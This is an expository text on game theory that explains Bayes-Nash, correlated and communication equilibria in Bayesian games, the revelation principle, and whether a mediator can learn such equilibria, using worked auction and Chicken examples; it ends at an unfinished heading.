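# Communication equilibria and recommendation-only correlated equilibria in Bayesian games, and whether they can be learned

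## Bayesian games, correlated equilibrium and three ways to learn an equilibrium

A Bayesian game is a model of strategic choice in which each player knows something that the other players do not. A bidder in an auction, for example, knows what the item is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to her rivals. The economist John Harsanyi introduced these games in the late 1960s. Players can often do better with the help of a mediator, a trusted party that talks with each player in private and can recommend behaviour but cannot impose it. If the mediator makes recommendations without asking the players anything, the standard result is a strategic-form correlated equilibrium. If it first asks for their private information, as Roger Myerson proposed in 1982, the result is a communication equilibrium. *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025) shows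 that a mediator can learn the recommendation-only equilibria of common auctions from a moderate amount of data, but leaves open whether it can do the same for communication equilibria.

### Types, strategies and actions

A finite Bayesian game has players $1, \dots, n$. Player $i$ has a set $\Theta_i$ of possible types and a set $A_i$ of actions. Her type is her private information. Every player knows the prior $\rho$, which gives the probability of every combination of types. Player $i$'s payoff is $v_i(\theta; a)$ when the players' types are $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$ and their actions are $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.

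In the Bayesian games described by Fujii (2023) in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, chance draws the players' types from the prior, and each player learns only her own. Each player then chooses an action and receives a payoff that may depend on everyone's types and actions.

A small first-price auction shows all the parts. Two bidders want one item. Each bidder's value for it is independently either 4 or 10 dollars, with equal chances. Each may bid only 0, 3 or 6 dollars. The higher bidder gets the item and pays her bid, and a coin toss settles ties. A bidder's type is her value, and her action is her bid. The winner's payoff is her value minus her bid, and the loser's payoff is zero. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) studies the general version, with any finite set of values and bids.

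An action is the single move a player makes, such as "bid 6". A strategy is a plan that names an action for each type she might have, such as "bid 3 if the item is worth 4 to me, bid 6 if it is worth 10". A bidder with three possible bids and two possible values has $3^2 = 9$ strategies, while one with ten bids and twenty values has $10^{20}$. The number of strategies matters when a mediator has to draw whole strategies at random.

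### Bayes-Nash equilibrium and its approximations

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies, given the prior. The bidders are in such an equilibrium when both use the strategy just described, because neither type can gain by changing her bid. If the rival follows that strategy, she bids 3 half the time and 6 half the time. A bidder with value 4 who bids 3 then wins a quarter of the time and gains 1 when she wins, for an expected payoff of 0.25. She would earn nothing by bidding 0 and lose money by bidding 6. A bidder with value 10 expects 3 from bidding 6 but only 1.75 from bidding 3.

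Computers often have to settle for slightly less than this, because an exact equilibrium can involve irrational numbers. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing her behaviour. With private information that sentence has two readings. The stricter one is interim: it looks at a player who already knows her type, and requires for every type $\theta_i$ that can occur and every alternative action $a_i'$ that

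$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(\theta; s(\theta)) \mid \theta_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[v_i(\theta; a_i', s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})) \mid \theta_i\big] - \varepsilon ,$$

where $s(\theta)$ lists the actions that the players' strategies pick and the subscript $-i$ stands for everybody except $i$. The looser reading is ex ante: it averages a player's gains over all the types she might turn out to have.

The interim gain from deviating can be much larger than the ex ante gain. Suppose both bidders always bid 3, whatever their values. A bidder with value 10 then wins half the time and expects 3.5, but by bidding 6 she would win for certain and get 4, an interim gain of half a dollar. If the value 10 comes up only once in a hundred auctions, her ex ante gain is half a cent. "Always bid 3" is therefore a very good approximate equilibrium ex ante, even though the rare bidder who most wants the item can gain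 substantially by deviating. In general, an interim guarantee of $\varepsilon$ implies the same guarantee ex ante, but an ex ante guarantee of $\varepsilon$ implies only an interim guarantee of $\varepsilon$ divided by the probability of the type. The two guarantees are equivalent only at $\varepsilon = 0$, for all types that can occur.

The choice also affects which payoffs one can estimate from samples. Fu and Lin use the interim reading partly because a bidder's ex ante payoff depends on the randomness of her own value. Even with a single bidder, no finite number of samples is enough to estimate that payoff for all value distributions and all bidding strategies at once. Interim payoffs hold her own value fixed, so they avoid this problem.

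### Why Bayes-Nash equilibria are hard to find

The small auction above can be solved with a few sums, but nobody has a fast method that works for all games. Computer scientists place the problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. For many of these problems, nobody has found an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the input. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium (mutual best replies in a game without private information) is PPAD-complete even with two players.

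In that two-player case, an algorithm only somewhat slower than polynomial exists if a fixed error is allowed. Allowing a small fixed error no longer helps when players have private information. Rubinstein (2014), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, finding even an $\varepsilon$-approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in two-player games where the number of types grows but each player has a constant number of actions. Larger errors can be achieved efficiently in some games. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games with two actions per type. Its interim error is 0.191 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, which is too coarse for most purposes.

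Auctions have simple rules, but their equilibria are mostly hard to compute too. Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues showed that a discrete first-price auction may have no equilibrium unless bidders randomise. An equilibrium with randomised bids always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete when bidders may hold different beliefs about one another. In *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that when bidders share a common prior under which values may be correlated, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists is NP-hard. The randomised case remained open until October 2026, when Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete there too, even if a constant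 error is allowed and there are only three possible bids.

Their proof uses the probability that a certain bidder bids high to represent a number between 0 and 1. It then constructs small groups of bidders such that, in any approximate equilibrium, one bidder's number must be close to the sum of two others', or to one minus another's. Chains of these constraints can form loops, so that each number depends on itself. Finding an equilibrium is hard because doing so also solves this whole circular system.

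The one exception is when bidders draw their values independently from the same continuous distribution. Equilibria can then be computed efficiently, according to *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026). The complexity remains open when values are independent but follow different distributions, which is the textbook case of an auction among unequal bidders.

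These are all worst-case results, and an equilibrium may be easy to find in particular auctions. They still undermine the Bayes-Nash equilibrium as a general prediction, because if no algorithm can find the equilibrium in reasonable time, there is little reason to expect that bidders will.

### Correlated equilibrium

In 1974 Robert Aumann proposed an equilibrium in which players need not act independently. In Chicken, a game without types, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Each cell lists the row driver's payoff, then the column driver's.

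| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Swerve | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

When the drivers choose independently, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves, and their payoffs add up to 9. In the third, each driver dares with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67.

Suppose a mediator draws a pair of recommendations at random. With probability 1/2 both drivers are told to swerve, and each of the two pairs in which exactly one driver dares has probability 1/4. The mediator tells each driver only her own recommendation. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "swerve", so she earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "swerve" infers that the other swerves with probability 2/3, so she earns 14/3 whether she swerves or dares. Neither driver can therefore gain by disobeying if the other obeys.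 Each expects 5.25, which is more than in the randomised Nash equilibrium, and their total payoff is higher than in any of the three Nash equilibria.

For a general game without types, a distribution $\pi$ over action profiles is an $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[v_i(a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[v_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})\big] - \varepsilon$$

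for every player $i$ and every function $\phi$ from her actions to her actions. The function $\phi$ is a policy of disobedience: whenever the mediator recommends $a_i$, play $\phi(a_i)$. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is Aumann's equilibrium.

The mediator in Chicken cannot keep raising the chance that both drivers swerve without giving them a reason to disobey. If it raises that chance to 0.6 and lowers the other two recommended outcomes to 0.2 each, obedient drivers expect 5.4 each, but a driver who ignores the advice and always dares expects 5.6. The new scheme is therefore only a 0.2-approximate equilibrium, and the drivers get the extra 0.15 each only if both pass up the gain from daring.

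Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The unknown in a correlated equilibrium is the joint distribution $\pi$, which enters the inequality linearly, whereas the unknowns in a Nash equilibrium are the players' separate probabilities, which multiply one another. Linear programming therefore finds correlated equilibria easily in two-player games where Nash equilibria are intractable, a contrast that Hartline (2026) stresses in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

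### What private information changes

In Chicken, the mediator recommends only actions, and it has nothing to ask the players because everybody knows all the payoffs. Types allow more possibilities, and the literature has several definitions of correlated equilibrium for Bayesian games that are not equivalent. Fujii compares four, which differ mainly in how much the mediator knows about the players' types when it makes its recommendations, and in whether it had to ask the players for their types.

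In the earlier auction, where the values 4 and 10 are equally likely, a mediator that asks nothing can give a bidder a strategy. Her bid then depends on her own value and the mediator's random draw, but it cannot respond to her rival's value. A mediator that asks both bidders for their values can base its recommendations on both values, for instance by recommending a bid of 6 to both bidders when both values are 10 and a bid of 3 to both otherwise.

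This rule fails because a bidder with value 10 can gain by misreporting. If she reports truthfully and obeys, her expected payoff is 2.75. If she reports 4 instead, the mediator tells her rival to bid 3 in every case, so she can bid 6 and win for certain, for a payoff of 4. Asking players for reports gives the mediator more information to base its recommendations on, but it also lets players influence those recommendations by lying.

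### Three meanings of learning

So far we have assumed that somebody knows the game and computes the equilibrium. Researchers also use "learning" an equilibrium to mean three different tasks. These tasks differ in who learns and what is unknown, so a theorem about one rarely answers questions about another.

The oldest task is to reach an equilibrium through repeated play, without computing one beforehand. The same players meet in every round, and each adjusts her behaviour to what has happened. The standard measure is swap regret. To find hers, a driver in repeated Chicken would take all the rounds in which she dared and ask how much more she would have earned by swerving in them, then do the reverse for the rounds in which she swerved. As Hartline explains, the players have no swap regret exactly when the frequencies of their joint actions form a correlated equilibrium. If each player's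 swap regret averages at most $\varepsilon$ per round, these frequencies form an $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium. Each player can run her own algorithm without central coordination, and the correlation comes from the shared history. In a Bayesian game, the players' types vary from round to round, and the kind of regret a player must keep small depends on the kind of correlated equilibrium that play is meant to approach.

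In the task that Fu and Lin study, the mediator knows the rules of the auction, so it can compute every payoff from the values and the bids, but it does not know the prior, which is how often each value occurs. It has only independent samples of the bidders' values, which might come from market research, surveys or simulation. Nobody needs to play while it learns. The question is how many samples it needs (the sample complexity). Fu and Lin (2020), in *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions*, had already answered this for Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In a first-price auction with $n$ bidders, on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate interim payoffs under all strategies in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid, and therefore to estimate all approximate equilibria.

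These few samples are enough, even though they will miss rare values. If the value 10 has probability 1/100, twenty draws of a rival's value will contain no 10 about four times in five. When values are independent, this omission has little effect on an interim estimate, because a rival's value that rare can shift a bidder's expected payoff by no more than about a hundredth of the payoff range.

The most recent task is to learn from observed outcomes when the payoffs are unknown. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the mediator knows who can move when and its own goal, but not the players' payoffs. It sees a single outcome after each round. It can send recommendations and offer payments, and it uses the players' responses to estimate how much each player prefers one option to another. Estimating this to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number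 of rounds that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Older methods for inferring preferences from behaviour usually assume that the observed play is already an equilibrium. Yorulmaz and Başar drop that assumption because players who are still adapting may be far from any equilibrium. They assume instead that the players learn through repeated play and keep their own regret low.

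## How a mediator that only recommends works

A mediator can coordinate the players without asking them anything. It recommends a whole strategy to each player, listing an action for each of her possible types, and she looks up the action for her actual type. This turns the Bayesian game into a game without types, in which each player's move is a strategy and her payoff is an average over all the types that chance might draw. Aumann's definition of correlated equilibrium applies unchanged to this new game and gives the strategic-form correlated equilibrium.

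### Handing out whole strategies

The procedure has four steps.

1. The mediator draws a strategy profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, one strategy for each player, from a distribution $\sigma$ that everybody knows.
2. It gives each player $i$ her own strategy $s_i$ in private.
3. Chance draws the types $\theta$ from the prior $\rho$, independently of the mediator's draw, and each player learns her own type.
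4. Each player acts. If she obeys, she plays $s_i(\theta_i)$, the action that her strategy names for her type.

Steps 2 and 3 could come in either order because neither draw affects the other. This independence is part of what "recommendation-only" means here. *Implementability of correlated and communication equilibrium outcomes in incomplete information games* also allows messages that reflect the players' types without anyone reporting them, because some outside factor affects both the messages and the types. For example, a geological survey might influence both the advice that oil companies receive and what they privately believe about a field.

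The distribution $\sigma$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate strategic-form correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every function $\phi$ from her strategies to her strategies,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i(\theta; s(\theta))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i(\theta; (\phi(s_i))(\theta_i),\, s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big] - \varepsilon .$$

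The left side is player $i$'s expected payoff when everybody obeys. The right side is her expected payoff when only she disobeys. She reads her recommended strategy $s_i$, replaces it with another strategy $\phi(s_i)$, and plays the action $\phi(s_i)$ prescribes for her type, while the others still play $s_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$. Both payoffs are averaged over her own type as well as the others' types, so $\varepsilon$ is an ex ante guarantee.

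A bidder with nine strategies has $9^9$, or about 387 million, such functions $\phi$, but we don't need to check each one. Her bid after receiving one strategy with one value doesn't affect her payoff when she receives another strategy or has another value, so we can check each case separately. When $\varepsilon = 0$, we only need to check whether another bid would give her a higher payoff for each strategy she might receive and each value she might have, which takes 36 comparisons.

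The small auction from before shows how obedience can work. In one equilibrium, both bidders bid 3 with value 4 and 6 with value 10 (the high strategy). In another, both bid 0 with value 4 and 3 with value 10 (the low strategy). Suppose the mediator recommends the high strategy to both bidders with probability 3/8 and the low strategy to both with probability 3/8. With the remaining probability 1/4, it recommends the high strategy to one bidder and the low strategy to the other, and each bidder is equally likely to get the high one. A bidder who receives either strategy then infers that her rival has the same one with probability 3/4.

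| Strategy she reads | Her value | Payoff if she obeys | Payoff from the best other bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 0.375 (bid 3) | 0.25 (bid 0) |
| High | 10 | 3.25 (bid 6) | 2.625 (bid 3) |
| Low | 4 | 0.75 (bid 0) | 0.625 (bid 3) |
| Low | 10 | 4.375 (bid 3) | 3.75 (bid 6) |

Obeying is best in all four cases, so this is a strategic-form correlated equilibrium. Yet a quarter of the time the bidders have different strategies, and those pairs are not equilibria on their own, because a bidder who knew her rival had the high strategy would not follow the low one. She follows it because she thinks her rival probably has the low strategy too, and she would stop obeying if that probability fell below one half.

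The mediator loses nothing by sending strategies rather than some other kind of signal. Suppose it showed each bidder a coloured card, and each bidder had settled on a strategy for every colour. The mediator could instead send each bidder the strategy she had chosen for her colour. If two colours lead to the same strategy, she now learns slightly less. She could not gain by deviating when she knew the colour, so she cannot gain when she knows less. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, call the general result the canonical representation of correlated equilibrium. They also review laboratory experiments in which a mediator offers advice. The vast majority of subjects follow it, though it is hard to tell which of several possible reasons they have.

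For approximate equilibria, it matters that $\phi$ may replace every strategy at once. Fujii points out that approximation becomes too easy under a weaker notion, in which the player may replace only one strategy and must obey whenever she receives any other. If the mediator draws all strategies with equal probability, each one comes up so rarely that replacing it gains almost nothing. In the small auction, a bidder who receives such random advice can gain at most 23 cents by replacing one strategy, but 75 cents by ignoring the advice altogether. With ten bids and twenty values, replacing one strategy gains at most $10^{-20}$ of the payoff range, even though the advice is still worthless.

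### Showing each player only one action

A player who receives a whole strategy also sees what the mediator would have told her if her type had been different. In an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium she does not. The mediator draws $s$ from $\sigma$ as before, but player $i$ sees only $s_i(\theta_i)$, the entry for her true type. The condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i(\theta; s(\theta))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \sigma}\big[v_i(\theta; \phi(\theta_i, s_i(\theta_i)),\, s_{-i}(\theta_{-i}))\big] - \varepsilon$$

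for every player $i$ and every function $\phi$ that picks an action from her type and her recommended action. Only the form of disobedience has changed. A player who holds the whole list can always ignore the other entries, so every strategic-form correlated equilibrium is also an agent-normal-form one. The converse is false.

The name "agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium" comes from treating each type of a player as a separate agent. The small auction has four agents, since each of the two bidders can have value 4 or value 10. Chance activates one agent for each bidder, and the other two earn nothing and affect nobody. An agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium is an ordinary correlated equilibrium among these four agents, each of whom hears only her own recommendation.

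Fujii finds it difficult to describe a natural situation in which a mediator would work like this. To show a bidder only the entry for her true value, somebody has to know that value. But a mediator who knows all the values has no reason to draw strategies before taking the values into account. It could instead choose recommendations to suit the actual combination of values, which gives it more options, and Fujii considers the Bayesian solution the better concept for that case. Asking the bidder for her value does not solve the problem, because unless the mediator can check her answer, she could name a different value and see a different entry.

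Suppose a trade association knows what each of its members would pay for an item, and privately advises all of them before chance picks the two who will meet in an auction. Each member sees only her own advice. The association knows every member's type, but because it gives advice so early, it cannot adapt that advice to a particular pair of bidders. This matches the agent normal form exactly, although few real mediators are in that position.

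The agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium also makes sense without a mediator. Forges (2023), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, recalls Aumann's 1987 theorem that if players maximise their expected payoffs given beliefs that come from a common prior, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium distribution. Applied to the four agents, the theorem makes this equilibrium a prediction of how they will behave, whatever the source of their information. It is easier to defend as a prediction than as a procedure for a mediator.

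### Which behaviour can a draw of strategies produce?

To compare mediators that know different things, it helps to look only at the behaviour they produce. Call $\pi$ a rule if it assigns to every combination of types $\theta$ a probability distribution over action profiles, and write $\pi(\theta; a)$ for the probability of the actions $a$ when the types are $\theta$. When the players obey, a draw of strategies from $\sigma$ produces the rule

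$$\pi(\theta; a) = \Pr_{s \sim \sigma}\big(s(\theta) = a\big).$$

Fujii calls a rule strategy-representable if some distribution $\sigma$ produces it in this way. The rule in the previous section that recommended 6 to both bidders only when both values were 10 is not strategy-representable. A bidder's entry for the value 10 is already on her list before anyone knows her rival's value, so her chance of bidding 6 when her own value is 10 cannot depend on her rival's value.

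The test is based on conditional independence, which means that, given a player's own type, her action is independent of the other players' types. According to Fujii, the economist Françoise Forges singled out this property in 1993 when she compared definitions of correlated equilibrium for Bayesian games. Every strategy-representable rule has the property, but Fujii gives a rule that has it and that no draw of strategies can reproduce. This is possible because the test applies to one player's action at a time, while strategy-representability also restricts how the players' actions go together across different combinations of types. The definitions of correlated equilibrium for these games are easy to get wrong. *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (Forges, 2006) re-examined some of them because of a mistake in her earlier paper.

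Fujii also proves an exact characterisation. A rule is strategy-representable if and only if it is a mixture of finitely many rules under which the players act independently given their types. In symbols, there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_T$ that add up to 1 and, for each $t$, probabilities $\pi_i^t(a_i \mid \theta_i)$ such that

$$\pi(\theta; a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i^t(a_i \mid \theta_i).$$

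Suppose first that some distribution $\sigma$ over the finitely many strategy profiles produces the rule. Once the mediator has drawn a profile $s$, each player's own type determines her action. The players' actions are therefore trivially independent given their types. The rule is a mixture of these deterministic rules, with weights $\sigma(s)$.

For the other direction, the mediator can produce any single component $t$ of the mixture without knowing the players' types. For each player $i$ and each type $\theta_i$ she might have, it independently draws an action from $\pi_i^t(\cdot \mid \theta_i)$, then gives each player the list of her draws. A bidder with two possible values, for example, gets a list with two entries. When the types turn out to be $\theta$, each player uses only the entry for her own type. The other entries can be anything, and their probabilities sum to 1, so the players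 take the actions $a$ with probability $\prod_i \pi_i^t(a_i \mid \theta_i)$, as required. To produce the whole mixture, the mediator first picks a component $t$ with probability $w_t$, keeps its choice secret, and then draws the lists for that component.

The mediator coordinates the players only by picking a component at random, with probabilities $w_t$. Within a component the players act independently, but they do not know which component the mediator picked, so a player's own recommendation can tell her something about the others'. In repeated play, if the players randomise independently in every round, their average behaviour over $T$ rounds is a mixture of this form with weights $1/T$, so it is always strategy-representable.

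### What the unused entries can reveal

The construction in the proof is only one way to produce a given rule. A rule specifies the joint distribution of the players' actions for each combination of types. It leaves open how the entries on one player's list are correlated, because only one of her types occurs. The mediator can correlate those entries in different ways without changing anybody's behaviour, but a player who sees the whole list may be able to exploit the correlation.

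Fujii gives a two-player example that can be described as a guessing game. A hider puts a coin in a red or a blue box, and a guesser names a box. The guesser earns 1 if she names the right box and 0 otherwise. The hider always earns 0, so she has no reason to disobey the mediator. The guesser has two equally likely types, A and B, which don't affect either player's payoff. The hider has only one type.

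In one scheme, the mediator makes three separate tosses of a fair coin: one for the guesser's entry for type A, one for her entry for type B, and one for the hider's box. In the other scheme it picks one of these four rows with equal probability:

| Guesser's entry for type A | Guesser's entry for type B | Hider's box |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | red |
| blue | blue | red |
| red | blue | blue |
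| blue | red | blue |

Both schemes produce the same rule, in which each of the four combinations of guess and box has probability 1/4 whether the guesser has type A or type B. An obedient guesser wins half the time. Someone who recorded types and actions for a thousand rounds of obedient play could not tell the schemes apart.

With the separate tosses, the guesser's list contains no information about the box. She wins half the time whatever she names, so she gains nothing by disobeying, and this scheme is a strategic-form correlated equilibrium. The scheme that uses the table is not, because the guesser can work out the box from her list. The coin is in the red box if her two entries match and in the blue box if they differ, so by reading both entries she can win every time and raise her expected payoff from 1/2 to 1.

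It is still an agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium. A guesser who sees only "red" for her actual type considers two rows possible, one with the coin in each box, so she learns nothing about where the coin is. She could find it only by comparing the two entries, much as in simple encryption, where neither the scrambled message nor the key reveals anything alone.

The mediator in this game can avoid the leak by tossing separate coins, but in some games it cannot. Suppose the guesser may also decline to guess, which gives type A 0.6 for certain and type B nothing. The hider now earns 1 if the guesser declines and 0 otherwise, so she still does not care which box she uses. The mediator tosses a coin to choose the box, and would like type A to decline and type B to name the right box.

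This works if each type sees only her own entry. Type A sees "decline", learns nothing about the coin, and prefers the 0.6 from declining to the 0.5 she would expect from guessing. Type B sees the right answer and earns 1. Averaged over the two types, the guesser's expected payoff is 0.8 and the hider's is 0.5.

The arrangement fails if the mediator hands over the whole list, because type A can read the entry for type B, name that box, and earn 1 instead of 0.6. No other way of drawing the list prevents this, because type B's entry must name the right box to produce the desired behaviour. To keep type A declining, the mediator must make its advice vague enough that she can never be more than 60 percent sure of the box. Type B reads the same list, so she then wins at most 60 percent of the time. The guesser's expected payoff therefore falls from 0.8 to at most 0.6 if the hider is still to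 get 0.5.

Fujii credits Forges with the general result that the restriction can affect payoffs as well as behaviour. In some games, agent-normal-form correlated equilibria give the players combinations of expected payoffs that no strategic-form correlated equilibrium can.

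## How a mediator that first asks for types works

A mediator that hands out whole strategies never learns the players' types, so it cannot adapt one player's advice to what another player knows. To do that, it must first ask the players for their types. Roger Myerson worked out how in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). He had in mind the owner of a firm whose managers have private information and take actions she cannot observe. She wants the best result for herself, and she can question the managers, instruct them and make some of the decisions.

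If the owner has no decisions of her own and no stake in the result, the problem is a Bayesian game with a neutral mediator. Françoise Forges studied this case in *An approach to communication equilibria* (1986), and economists now call its solution a communication equilibrium. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca note in *Interacting mechanisms* (2024) that the concept was already implicit in Myerson's paper, although he did not develop it there.

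### Asking, drawing and recommending

The procedure has five steps.

1. Chance draws the types $\theta$ from the prior $\rho$, and each player learns her own.
2. Each player privately reports a type to the mediator. Her report may be false, and the mediator cannot check it.
3. The mediator draws an action profile $a$ from a distribution $\pi(\hat\theta)$, where $\hat\theta$ lists the reported types. Everybody knows in advance which distribution goes with which reports.
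4. The mediator privately tells each player $i$ her own action $a_i$ and nothing else.
5. Each player chooses any action she likes. Payoffs depend on the true types and the chosen actions.

Here $\pi$ is a rule in the sense of the previous section, but it no longer has to be strategy-representable, because the mediator draws the actions after hearing from everybody in the elicitation phase (step 2).

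The rule $\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate communication equilibrium if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\theta)}\big[v_i(\theta; a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\psi(\theta_i),\, \theta_{-i})}\big[v_i(\theta; \phi(\theta_i, a_i),\, a_{-i})\big] - \varepsilon$$

for every player $i$, every function $\psi$ from her types to her types, and every function $\phi$ that picks an action from her true type and her recommended action. The left side is her payoff when everybody is honest and obedient. On the right side only she deviates. When her type is $\theta_i$ she reports $\psi(\theta_i)$, and when she then hears $a_i$ she plays $\phi(\theta_i, a_i)$. Her lie changes the distribution from which the mediator draws everybody's actions, so it can change what the other players do as well as what she hears. It does not change her payoff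 function, which still depends on her true type.

This is the ex ante form of the condition. *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005) uses the interim form, which is equivalent when $\varepsilon = 0$. In the small auction, a bidder who knows her value can report either of two values and then respond to each of three recommended bids with any of three bids, so she has $2 \times 3^3 = 54$ ways to behave. Reporting honestly and obeying the recommendation must be at least as good for her as each of the other 53. Each comparison is linear in $\pi$, so linear programming can find communication equilibria in small games.

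Every finite Bayesian game has at least one communication equilibrium, because the mediator can take any Bayes-Nash equilibrium and recommend to each player what her reported type would play in it. A player who misreports her type doesn't change the others' recommendations and learns only what another of her types would do, which she already knew.

### Why lying and disobeying must be ruled out together

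A communication equilibrium must rule out gains from lying and then disobeying, as well as gains from doing only one of the two. A player who lies has no particular reason to obey afterwards, because the mediator chose its recommendation for a type she does not have.

Misreporting a type and disobeying a recommendation can also gain a player more together than the sum of what each would gain alone. Under the earlier auction rule that recommends 6 to both bidders only when both report 10, a bidder with value 10 gains 0.75 by reporting 4 and obeying, and 0.25 by reporting 10 and bidding 6 whatever she hears. She gains 1.25 by reporting 4 and then bidding 6.

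In other games, a player gains nothing by only lying about her type or only disobeying the recommendation, but she gains by doing both. Lying alone doesn't help because the resulting recommendation suits the wrong type. However, she may learn from it what the other players will do, and she can then choose a better action for her true type. Fujii points out that a definition Mansour and colleagues used in 2022 for two-player games rules out gains from lying alone and from disobeying alone, but not from combining them, so it accepts some rules that players would not follow.

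### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, if players can reach some behaviour in equilibrium by exchanging messages with a mediator, they can also reach it in an equilibrium of the five steps where they report their types truthfully and obey the recommendations. This holds even if the original mediator asks about something other than types, gives hints instead of recommending actions, or goes back and forth with the players several times.

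To prove it, take any mediator that exchanges one round of messages with the players. Each player $i$ sends a report $r_i$ from some finite set, which need not have anything to do with types. The mediator then draws messages $m = (m_1, \dots, m_n)$ with probability $\gamma(m \mid r)$ and sends each player her own. A player's strategy in this larger game has two parts. She sends $r_i$ with probability $\beta_i(r_i \mid \theta_i)$, and after seeing $m_i$ she plays $a_i$ with probability $\alpha_i(a_i \mid \theta_i, r_i, m_i)$. Together the players' strategies produce the rule

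$$\pi(\theta; a) = \sum_{r} \prod_{i} \beta_i(r_i \mid \theta_i) \sum_{m} \gamma(m \mid r) \prod_{i} \alpha_i(a_i \mid \theta_i, r_i, m_i).$$

Suppose these strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the larger game. A new mediator can reproduce the rule by carrying out the players' strategies for them. It asks each player for her type and uses $\beta_i$ to draw the report that type would have sent. If a player used to send a certain report half the time, for example, the new mediator draws it with probability 1/2. It then runs the old mediator's procedure on these reports to obtain the messages, uses $\alpha_i$ to draw the action each player would have taken on seeing hers, and recommends that action. When everybody is honest and obedient, the result is exactly $\pi$.

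It remains to show that nobody wants to deviate. Suppose player $i$ has type $\theta_i$ and could gain by reporting $\theta_i'$ to the new mediator and playing $\phi(a_i)$ whenever she hears $a_i$. Then she could have made the same gain with the old one. She would have drawn her report from $\beta_i(\cdot \mid \theta_i')$, waited for her message, used $\alpha_i(\cdot \mid \theta_i', r_i, m_i)$ to draw an action $a_i$, and played $\phi(a_i)$ instead. The other players' behaviour has the same distribution in both cases, so her payoff is the same too. But the old strategies were an equilibrium, so no such gain exists. $\blacksquare$

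Conversely, players can reach every communication equilibrium with the help of some mediator, because the five-step procedure is itself one way of exchanging messages. The rules that players can reach with a mediator are therefore exactly the communication equilibria. The same simulation works for a longer exchange, with the new mediator simulating every round. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, recall that the principle covers arbitrary communication, even without a limit on the number of rounds.

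According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several researchers, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayes-Nash equilibrium in the late 1970s. Myerson's 1982 version also covered players who choose their own actions.

The principle guarantees that honesty and obedience form an equilibrium, but there may be others. Suppose player 1 knows whether her type is H or L, player 2 chooses between actions h and l, and both earn 1 if the action matches the type. The mediator recommends the action that matches the report. If the players are honest and obedient, both always earn 1. They also always earn 1 in a second equilibrium, where player 1 always lies and player 2 always does the opposite of the recommendation. In a third equilibrium, player 1 reports at random and player 2 ignores the recommendation.

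Recommendations that should never occur also cause a difficulty. In an example from Gerardi and Myerson, only player 1 acts, and one combination of types is impossible. If player 2 lies, the two reports form this combination with probability 1/2. The mediator then recommends an action that gives both players $-1$, although player 1 has another action that would give both of them 1. This threat keeps player 2 honest. It is consistent with Nash equilibrium, since player 1 never has to carry it out when both players are honest. But if she did hear the recommendation, she would know player 2's true type from her own and would ignore the advice.

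If the players must behave sensibly even after unexpected recommendations, communication adds nothing to the Bayes-Nash equilibria of that game. The usual form of the revelation principle can also fail. In another example, player 2 has three types, but the mediator has to offer her five possible reports. Neither problem arises when every combination of types has positive probability, because an honest player then never receives an unexpected recommendation.

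### When the outcome is imposed instead

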